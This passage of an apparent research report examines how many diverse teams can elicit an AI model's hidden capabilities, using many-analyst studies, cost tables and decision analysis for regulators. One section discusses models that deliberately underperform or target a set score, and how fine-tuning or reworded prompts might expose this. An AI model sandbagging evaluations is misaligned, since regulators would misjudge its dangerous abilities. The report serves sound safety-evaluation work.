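If organisers knew which traits of a team drive its results, they could choose teams by those traits. Studies in which many researchers analyse the same data suggest that such traits are hard to identify.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates, given as odds ratios where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

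Neither expertise nor initial beliefs explained much of the variation. Of the nine teams with the strongest statistical credentials, 78% found a significant effect, compared with 68% of the others, and estimates varied about equally in both groups. The correlation between team leaders' initial beliefs and their results was 0.14. Teams with plans that other analysts had rated highly got about the same estimates as the rest.

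Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, tried harder to explain why teams' results differed. Their 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy. AI agents later reanalysed the same data in two of the studies in the section on recruiting teams. Of the teams' 89 conclusions, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 were that these data could not test it. Breznau and colleagues coded 107 decisions made by at least three teams, along with the teams' expertise and attitudes. These factors left unexplained 95.2% of the total variance in the estimates and 82.4% of the variance between teams. Researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2% of the total variance.

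Critics have proposed simpler explanations for both results. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, points out that Breznau's teams tested several hypotheses, because they could combine different measures of immigration with six measures of policy support, from pensions to housing. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a later multi-analyst study, describes two reanalyses of the football data. One identified four interpretations of the research question and attributed the variation to the question's lack of clarity. The other found that results varied less among the teams their peers had more confidence in. If the critics are right, a clearer question would have removed some of the spread.

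Other evidence on skill is mixed. In *The reliability of replications*, teams tried to reproduce published results from existing materials. Differences between teams accounted for about a third of the variance in success, but statistical skill was not associated with success. Teams with more transparent materials succeeded more often. By contrast, *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, which collected 38 analyses of brain-imaging data, reports that experience mattered.

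These studies are only a partial guide to elicitation. Their teams had no answer key, while a program can often check whether an AI model has solved a task, so better elicitation skill should lead more clearly to a higher score. Sometimes one recorded choice also explains a lot, as the choice between dollars and shares did for the AI agents that measured trading volume. Still, an organiser shouldn't expect CVs to predict which teams will differ, or expect method, tools and access to explain the whole spread. Four or even ten teams are too few to test a hundred possible causes statistically, so the logs are a better place to look for explanations.

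### Causes of misreading

It is easy to mistake unequal effort for a difference in skill or method. For example, a team that spent half its budget may score 12 points less than a team that spent all of it. The organiser can easily fix this by having every team record its score at fixed levels of spending, then comparing teams at the same level. The resulting curves also show whether scores were still rising when the money ran out.

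Scores near the maximum leave little room for a spread, as in Palisade's first contest. So do scores near zero, for example if every team gets 1% or 2% on a set of dangerous and difficult tasks. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) describes a similar effect in the middle of a scale. When AI raters gave most answers between 70 and 80, differences between patients and between repeated runs both looked small. Under a different protocol that used a rubric, the standard deviation rose from 2.87 to 6.31 points between patients and from 5.79 to 9.08 between runs. The rubric may also have brought out real differences, so the narrow band may not explain the whole change.

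Comparing the odds of success instead of percentages partly corrects for this. Going from 96% to 99% multiplies the odds by more than four, while going from 50% to 53% multiplies them by 1.13. But no transformation can recover ability that the tasks don't measure. The organiser needs harder tasks if all the teams score close to 100%, and easier ones if they all score close to zero.

Faulty tasks also narrow the spread, because every team fails them, and they make headroom look larger than it is. The organiser should check that a person or a reference solution can pass an unsolved task before treating it as a sign of a shared shortfall. Score records can also be wrong. Bulut found one run with a reported score of 69.6% whose file listed every task as unsolved, and another with a reported 52.8% whose file listed 89.8% of tasks as unsolved. Recalculating every total from the task-by-task results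 catches such errors quickly.

Weak teams can make the headroom look smaller or larger than it is. If all the teams are weak, they may agree on a low score despite their different backgrounds. If only one is weak, it can inflate the spread. Scores of 70, 71 and 72 have a standard deviation of 1, and adding a team with 40 raises it to 15.5. The usual formula would then predict that six more teams would raise the best score by about 8 points, although the scores of the three good teams give no reason to expect that. Repeating the analysis without the lowest team helps, as does requiring every team to reach a known score on a different model before the main exercise.

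Weak teams also can't rule out explanations. In the example with the score of 51, suppose that if the missing network were the real cause, the new team would still have a 30% chance of misusing its connection and scoring 51. The chance that the model can do no more would then rise from 50% to 58% instead of 62.5%.

The hardest case is a model that deliberately holds back in front of every team. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) gives the mathematical reason in a related setting. It treats a score as the sum of the model's true ability, a systematic effect of the question's wording, and noise. Adding any constant to the ability and subtracting it from the wording effect leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so scores alone can't separate the two. A model that hid 20 points from every team would introduce the same kind of constant, so its scores alone wouldn't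 reveal the hidden points.

Jo and Wilson's remedy is to vary the wording at random. In 38 of 56 tests on small open models, the original wording gave a systematically different score from the reworded versions, by up to 15 percentage points. Diverse teams can expose deliberate underperformance in a similar way, but only if at least one team does something that stops it. Fine-tuning is a good candidate because it exposed one of the sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' game. If one of five teams used fine-tuning and it stopped the underperformance, the organiser would see four similar low scores and one much higher score, and should not treat the high score as an outlier.

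A model might also aim for a particular score. One possible sign is that its total barely changes between runs even though it solves very different tasks each time, because chance would normally make the total vary too. But a model that deliberately failed the same tasks every time, even after training, would get the same scores as a model that couldn't solve them. The organiser would then need other evidence, such as the model's unedited reasoning or measurements of its internal activity.

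## What diversification costs and when it pays

Several teams cost more than one, and the organiser could instead spend the difference on improving a single team. An informative spread is worth paying for only if it might change what someone does.

### The costs

| Cost | Why it rises with several teams |
|---|---|
| Recruiting | The organiser has to find and vet teams that really differ, and may have to hire some of them |
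| Set-up | Each team builds and debugs its own toolchain |
| Secure access | Every extra team is another place from which the model could leak |
| Coordination | Someone has to answer questions, send corrections and score everyone's logs |
| Delay | The round lasts as long as the slowest team |
| Weaker teams | Each team gets only part of a fixed budget |

Safety engineering gives a rough idea of the total cost. *Tolerance of Design Faults*, by Powell, Arlat and colleagues, cites a real system in which design diversity added 42–71% to the cost of the work from functional specification to system test. That range excludes the requirements, which the developers wrote only once. The paper also cites another study that put the extra cost at 60%. Elicitation has one-off costs too, such as the tasks and the scoring program, so doubling the number of teams need not double the total cost.

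Entrants who tied in Palisade's first contest spent between 17 and about 500 hours on set-up. A common toolchain would reduce this time. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that its standard toolchain for testing agents cut evaluation time from weeks to hours and removed common bugs. To limit shared flaws, organisers can share only the parts that run jobs, store logs and score answers, and let each team build the parts that affect how the model works.

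The same project ran 21,730 attempts for about $40,000, an average of just under $2 each. But *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on the agent set-up. Teams given the same number of attempts could therefore have very unequal budgets.

### What the result is worth

Suppose a regulator must either clear a model for release or hold it back. Clearing it costs 10 if headroom is large, because the safeguards were designed for a weaker model, and nothing if headroom is small. Holding it back costs 3 in either case. The regulator thinks large headroom is 50% likely. (These numbers are invented, like the others in this section's examples.)

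Without more evidence, clearing the model has an expected loss of 5 and holding it back has a loss of 3, so the regulator holds it back. Clearing has the lower expected loss only when the chance of large headroom is below 30%. The table also includes the probabilities of agreement from the previous section's Bayesian example.

| | Similar teams | Diverse teams |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the teams agree | 80% | 50% |
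| Chance of large headroom after agreement | 44% | 20% |
| Best choice after agreement, and its cost | Hold, 3 | Clear, 2 |
| Chance of large headroom after disagreement | 75% | 80% |
| Best choice after disagreement, and its cost | Hold, 3 | Hold, 3 |
| Expected cost | 3 | 2.5 |
| Value of the exercise | 0 | 0.5 |

Similar teams are worth nothing here because the regulator would hold the model back whatever they found. Diverse teams are worth up to 0.5, so the regulator should pay no more than that for them.

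The 0.5 assumes that the regulator interprets the result correctly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information this way, as the reduction in expected loss if people use it optimally, and notes that they may not. A regulator who took agreement between similar teams as proof of safety would clear the model 80% of the time, and the expected cost would rise from 3 to 4.1, which is worse than if the regulator had hired nobody.

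Doubt about whether the teams are diverse can also eliminate the value of the exercise. If they are equally likely to be diverse or similar, agreement between their scores leaves a 35% chance of large headroom, which is still above 30%. Checking whether the teams miss different tasks takes few resources by comparison, and in this case the whole value of the exercise depends on it.

A perfect test of headroom would be worth 1.5, since the regulator would pay the holding cost only half the time. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for funding AI trials, treats the value of perfect information as an upper bound and separately calculates the value of the information a particular experiment could provide. It recommends against an experiment that costs more than that second value, unless there is an independent reason to run it. In elicitation, one such reason would be to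 improve the safeguards, which is not one of the regulator's two options.

Leaks and delay, two of the costs in the first table, can offset much of the 0.5 even if the teams work for free. If each of four teams has a 1% chance of leaking the model, and leaking a model with large headroom is as bad as wrongly clearing it, the expected loss is about 0.2. If the holding cost builds up over 30 weeks at 0.1 a week, a five-week exercise adds 0.5 whenever it ends in clearance. That happens half the time, so the exercise's value falls to 0.25.

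### How the prior and the stakes change the answer

The next table keeps the same costs and varies the regulator's initial belief.

| Initial chance of large headroom | Choice without evidence | Value of similar teams | Value of diverse teams | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Clear | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 10% | Clear | 0 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| 20% | Clear | 0.18 | 0.64 | 1.40 |
| 30% | Either | 0.42 | 1.26 | 2.10 |
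| 40% | Hold | 0 | 0.88 | 1.80 |
| 50% | Hold | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 60% | Hold | 0 | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| 70% | Hold | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

Diverse teams are most useful when the regulator is undecided between clearing and holding. Below about 10% and above about 63%, no result from these teams would change the choice. Even similar teams have some value near 30%, where weak evidence can change it.

Multiplying both costs by ten also multiplies the value of the exercise by ten. But if only the cost of wrongly clearing the model rises, the value can fall to zero. With a prior of 50% and a cost of 20 instead of 10, clearing the model after the teams agree would have an average cost of 4, so the regulator would hold it back even if they agreed. Higher stakes give more reason to look for evidence, but they also require that evidence to be stronger. If the organiser could make the teams varied enough to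 agree only 5% of the time when headroom is large, instead of 20%, the exercise would be worth about 0.78 at these higher stakes.

*Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) applies the same test to companies choosing between AI models. For them, better information about quality matters economically only if it changes a deployment valuable enough to justify the measurement. In one of its calculations, better information led companies to choose models with higher-quality output and to spend more on them. Elicitation could likewise be worthwhile even if its only effect were to persuade a developer to spend more on safeguards.

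### One strong team with the whole budget

The main alternative is to give all the money to the best team available. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured part of what that money could buy. They gave models far more tokens than usual, let them summarise old work to free up memory, and let them submit answers repeatedly. On five benchmarks, they also compared one long attempt at each task with ten shorter attempts using the same total number of tokens, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded.

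| Benchmark | Gain from a larger token budget (points) | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts | Total tokens at which ten attempts overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
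| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |

The gains are averages over six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They run from the top of each benchmark's usual range of budgets to the study's limit, which was less than double the usual maximum for SWE-Bench Pro but several hundred times the usual amount for HealthBench. (The success rates for HealthBench are the share of answers that scored above the median.)

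On the three benchmarks where the models used tools, splitting a budget of less than several million tokens per task made the results worse. Splitting money among too many teams could also make results worse, because each team might run out before its method could work. A pilot can show roughly how much one team needs. That amount may be very large in cybersecurity, where all ten models tested on hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt.

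On HealthBench, longer attempts added almost nothing, but fresh attempts raised the success rate by 28 percentage points. So a team whose scores have stopped rising has learned only that its current way of spending money no longer helps. McFadyen and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results, because every run on the five benchmarks used one simple toolchain.

The case for a single long attempt is getting stronger. On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from dividing the budget. On FrontierMath, the three newest did worse with ten attempts than with one, although that comparison used only 12 problems. If this continues, teams that only repeat each other's approach will become a poorer use of money. The study doesn't show whether teams with different tools would also add less.

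A strong team could try several methods itself, much as Palisade entered several agents, and avoid most of the work of coordinating separate teams. But a single team also decides which methods to try seriously and when to give up on them, and a mistake in either decision affects every method.

The regulator's decision depends on how often a strong team would reach a plateau while headroom was still large. If it reached one 90% of the time when headroom was small and 60% of the time when it was large, a plateau would leave a 40% chance of large headroom, and the regulator would still hold the model back. For a plateau to justify clearance, the team would have to reach one less than 39% of the time when headroom was large. But a strong team might find the dangerous ability directly, which would settle the question more convincingly than any pattern of scores from weaker teams could.

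### The dispute over one good version

Safety engineers have argued for decades about whether to build several diverse programs or one good one. Hatton's *N-version design versus one good version* (1997) concludes that several diverse programs are more reliable and, in the long run, more cost-effective, especially when failure is expensive. Three ordinary programs combined by voting should be more reliable than one state-of-the-art program, even though their failures are related. Hatton also expected the advantage to grow as programs improved.

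Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, tested the last claim on existing data by removing the worst programs from the Knight–Leveson experiment to imitate a better development process. With all 27 programs, a voting group of three failed about 19 times less often than a single program (their later review gives a factor of ten). Removing the four worst programs reduced the ratio to 7, but removing the ten worst raised it to 59. The broad trend supported Hatton.

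The second dataset showed the opposite trend. Researchers had run 20 programs for aircraft sensors under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. Voting reduced failures by a factor of only 2 in the condition where single programs were most reliable, and by factors of 64 and 12 in the two where they were least reliable. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but conclude that nobody can assume diversity is always the cheaper option.

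Popov and Strigini (2001), in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, explain how both trends can occur. They imagine a list of possible faults, each with its own chance of surviving into a finished program. If no fault has more than a 10% chance, two separately written programs will on average fail together at most a tenth as often as one program fails. The same inequality holds for elicitation:

**E[θ²] ≤ θmax × E[θ]**

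Here θmax is the highest miss probability of any task. If 60% of teams miss the hardest task within the model's ability, a second team of the same kind will leave at most 60% of the average shortfall. If every team misses the same task, θmax is 1 and the guarantee disappears. The guarantee is therefore weakest when teams share a serious shortfall.

Popov and Strigini prove that making all faults rarer in the same proportion increases the relative gain from a second program. Making only one fault rarer can reduce that gain. For example, if two faults survive with probabilities of 10% and 4%, a single program has at least one of them 13.6% of the time and a pair shares at least one 1.2% of the time, about 12 times less often. If better checking eliminates the 4% fault, these figures become 10% and 1%, and the ratio falls to 10. Likewise, an elicitation team that fixes its rare, idiosyncratic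 mistakes leaves mostly the common ones, which a second team of the same kind is more likely to repeat.

An organiser therefore can't expect the same gain that somebody else's exercise achieved. Popov and colleagues point out that mixed pairs of programs in the Knight–Leveson experiment failed together 30 times as often as independence would predict, but only 1/64 as often as a single program failed. If the programs were 100 times more reliable, extrapolating from the first ratio would give a joint failure rate of one in a billion, while extrapolating from the second would give one in ten million.

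Most of these comparisons hold the quality of each program constant and leave out the price. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides based on the work of the computer scientist Lui Sha, divides a fixed amount of effort between the versions. It assumes that a program works with probability

**R = e^(−kCt/E)**

where C is the program's complexity, t is how long it has to run, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. Halving the effort squares this probability, so a program that would have worked 80% of the time works only 64% of the time. On these assumptions, the slides conclude, diversity does not win.

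That conclusion applies to three programs that need a majority. An elicitation exercise needs only one success, which makes dividing the effort more attractive. Suppose a team with the whole budget solves a task with probability s, and a team with half the budget does so with probability s². Two half-budget teams working independently both miss it with probability (1 − s²)², which is lower than the single team's 1 − s when s is above about 0.62. Splitting the budget therefore helps on tasks that the single team would usually solve, but hurts on harder ones.

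| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Full-budget team misses | 20% | 60% |
| Each half-budget team misses | 36% | 84% |
| Both half-budget teams miss, if independent | 13% | 71% |
| Both miss, if φ = 0.5 | 24% | 77% |

The advantage on easier tasks disappears once φ, the correlation between the two teams' misses, exceeds about 0.31. Nobody has shown that elicitation effort follows this formula, but it illustrates why an organiser who wants the highest score on very hard tasks should usually concentrate the budget unless the methods differ a lot.

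Sha's slides do recommend one kind of redundancy, a complex main system with a simple backup that meets only the critical requirements. A car with power steering, for example, keeps a mechanical link to the wheels. Elicitation organisers could similarly give 80% of the budget to one strong team and the rest to a small, very different team that attempts only the tasks that matter most to the decision. Two unequal teams give a less reliable estimate of the spread than several equal ones, but a single success by the small team on a task the strong team missed would show that the strong team's elicitation fell short.

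### Adding teams in stages

An organiser can sensibly start with two teams that differ as much as possible in method, tools and access, and decide later whether to add more. If the two teams get similar scores by solving the same tasks, that is stronger evidence of small headroom than the same agreement between two more similar teams.

Suppose the first two teams agree 90% of the time when headroom is small and 40% of the time when it is large. Suppose also that when those two agree, another two teams agree with them 89% of the time if headroom is small and 50% of the time if it is large. All four then agree 80% of the time when headroom is small and 20% when it is large, as in the regulator's example.

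If the first two teams disagree, the chance of large headroom rises from 50% to 86%. To lower that chance below 30%, the regulator would need evidence 14 times as likely under small headroom as under large, so the organiser can stop and recommend holding the model back. If the teams agree, the chance falls to 31% and the organiser hires the other two, whose result is now worth up to 0.77. This plan gives the same decisions as hiring all four at once but uses 3.3 teams on average. If each team costs 0.1, hiring in stages raises the net value from 0.1 to 0.17.

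The organiser should look more than one step ahead. *Value of Information* (2026) gives AI agents a rule for questioning their users, which is to ask the question with the highest positive value after subtracting its cost. An organiser who applied that rule to the first two teams alone would reject them, because a 31% chance of large headroom is still too high for clearance, even though the full plan is worthwhile. The organiser should stop only when no affordable series of further teams could change the decision, or when every such series would cost more than it is worth.

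When the first two teams disagree and the decision is still open, the next step is to find out why. If the teams differ in everything, comparing their scores can't show which difference mattered. In the previous section's example with eight teams, the most different pair scored 40 and 69. Suppose the weaker team often failed, according to its logs, because it had no network connection. A third team that copied its approach but added network tools would score 53, and a fourth that also removed the safeguards would score 63. Adding the tools would then account for 13 of the 29 points between the original pair, and removing the safeguards for another 10.

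The next team should go further in whatever direction explained most of the difference. In this case it might have more capable network tools than any team so far, or an agent that can run for several days. If it scores no higher, the organiser has some reason to think that direction offers no further gains. But if any score above 60 would be enough to hold the model back, the first pair's 69 would already have settled the question.

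Set-up costs affect when to switch methods. Wagner's *Software Quality Economics for Combining Defect-Detection Techniques* describes a typical technique as losing money at first, then quickly paying off, and finally finding so little that further use costs more than it saves. The best time to switch is when the net benefit peaks. The value of the second technique depends on how much it overlaps with the first.

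Wagner illustrates this with the railway-signalling experiment and hypothetical costs. Code checking costs 1,000 units to set up and 1,000 to carry out, while testing costs 2,000 to set up and 800 to carry out. In the experiment's second program, a second checker would find a further 19% of the faults and a tester a further 26%. But the second checker would cost only 1,000 units, because the checking tools are already in place, while the tester would cost 2,800. Repeating the method would find about twice as many faults per unit of money. If an earlier project had already paid for the testing set-up, the tester would find more faults for the money. Organisers who run several exercises can therefore diversify more cheaply than those who run one.

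Working in stages takes longer, because the second pair can't start until the first has finished. An organiser under time pressure may do better to run all the teams at once. In either case, later teams should not see earlier results, and the organiser should write down the stopping rule before the first scores arrive. Otherwise the organiser would be tempted to stop as soon as the teams agreed on a convenient answer.

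### What cheap AI agents change

Researchers used computers to produce diverse versions of programs cheaply long before today's AI models. In *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions*, Feldt (1998) used genetic programming, in which a computer evolves programs by variation and selection, to create 435 controllers for an aircraft braking system. That was enough to test assumptions about diversity that could hardly be tested with a few dozen human programmers.

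AI agents could do the same for elicitation. The 150-agent study of financial data cost about $10 per agent, and at that price recruiting and set-up would cost almost nothing. Similar teams wouldn't be worth hiring even at that price. In the regulator's example, a hundred agents that all missed the same tasks would still be worth 0, and their agreement might give false confidence.

Agents may be most useful for measuring the probabilities used in the value calculation, because an organiser could afford to try dozens of them on models with deliberately hidden abilities. These trials could also show which differences in software or method change the tasks that agents miss, so the organiser could spend the expensive human hours on those differences. Human teams might fail for other reasons, so a few should take part in the trials too.

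Running the tested model can cost much more than running the agents that elicit it. The hacking tests reported by McFadyen and colleagues had 71 tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. A team that reached the limit on every attempt would use 17.75 billion tokens, which would cost $17,750 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Running the full test with a hundred agents would therefore cost nearly $1.8 million. Trying them on a sample of tasks first would cost far less.

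### Who could pay and coordinate

*N-Version Programming*, a guide to the technique, points out that it needs several design teams, so an individual or a small team can't decide on their own to use it. Elicitation teams also need access to the model, which only the developer can grant if it is unreleased.

The developer may have too little reason to pay for diverse teams. Suppose it bears the full holding cost of 3 but only 4 of the 10 that a wrongly cleared model would cost everyone. With a 50% chance of large headroom, releasing the model would cost the developer 2 on average, less than the 3 for holding it, so it would release without further testing. Diverse teams would be worth only 0.1 to the developer, because even after they disagreed it would be nearly indifferent between holding and releasing. If it bore less than 3.75 of the damage, diverse teams would be worth nothing to it. For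 society, switching from release without testing to the regulator's policy with diverse teams would reduce the expected cost from 5 to 2.5.

Governments therefore have a stronger reason to pay, directly or by charging developers a fee. If a developer pays, an independent coordinator should still choose the teams and the stopping rule, because the developer benefits from early clearance. Prizes are another option, though the prize Palisade offered failed to attract the startups Palisade had invited.

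The government institutes that already test models together are the most obvious coordinators. They have secure facilities and staff with different backgrounds, and they can reuse tasks and scoring software from one exercise to the next. To get an informative spread, several institutes would have to attempt the same tasks in separate sealed rounds instead of dividing up a single evaluation. This would use more staff time and leave less for testing other risks. One institute could coordinate without entering a team, so that it had no score of its own to defend when it sent corrections or decided whether to add another team.
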